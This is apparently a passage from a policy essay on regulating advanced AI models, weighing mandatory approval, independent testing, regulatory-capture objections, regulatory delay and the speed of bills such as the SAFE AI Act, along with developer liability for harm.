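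If approval were mandatory, outside testing would no longer require a company's consent. But approval is only as good as the evidence a regulator accepts. Regulators made the mistake of clearing medical devices because they resembled earlier ones, and a new AI regulator could repeat that mistake, with far more users, if it accepted benchmark scores alone. Evaluators inside a company could also look at internal tests and failed runs, although they might become less independent if they relied on its staff to explain the results.

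Critics object that such rules would protect the largest companies. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase "regulatory capture" to describe a related plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The plan called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Sacks was not describing the three bills, but his objection applies to them too, because large companies can afford expensive tests more easily than new competitors can.

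That cost is a good reason to limit the most demanding tests to the most capable models and to let smaller developers share publicly funded evaluators. It is a weaker reason to require no independent tests, because companies would then continue to judge their own products. Rules can also delay useful models, and a delay of several months hurts people whom a model would have helped in that time. A regulator could shorten the delay by running its tests alongside the company's own and approving low-risk uses first.

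The bills may also be too slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and developers are likely to release several generations of models in that time. A law that named particular benchmarks could be out of date before it took effect, since FrontierMath's hardest tier went from unsolved to saturated in little more than a year. It would be better for the law to state what a developer must demonstrate, such as how often a model exceeds its instructions in realistic work, and let the regulator update the tests.

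Liability does not depend on any particular benchmark, because a developer would have to pay for harm even if its model had passed every test. Developers would therefore have a reason to look for faults that no regulator had thought of. Liability would work less well when a victim could not trace the harm to a model, or when the damage was greater than the developer could pay for.
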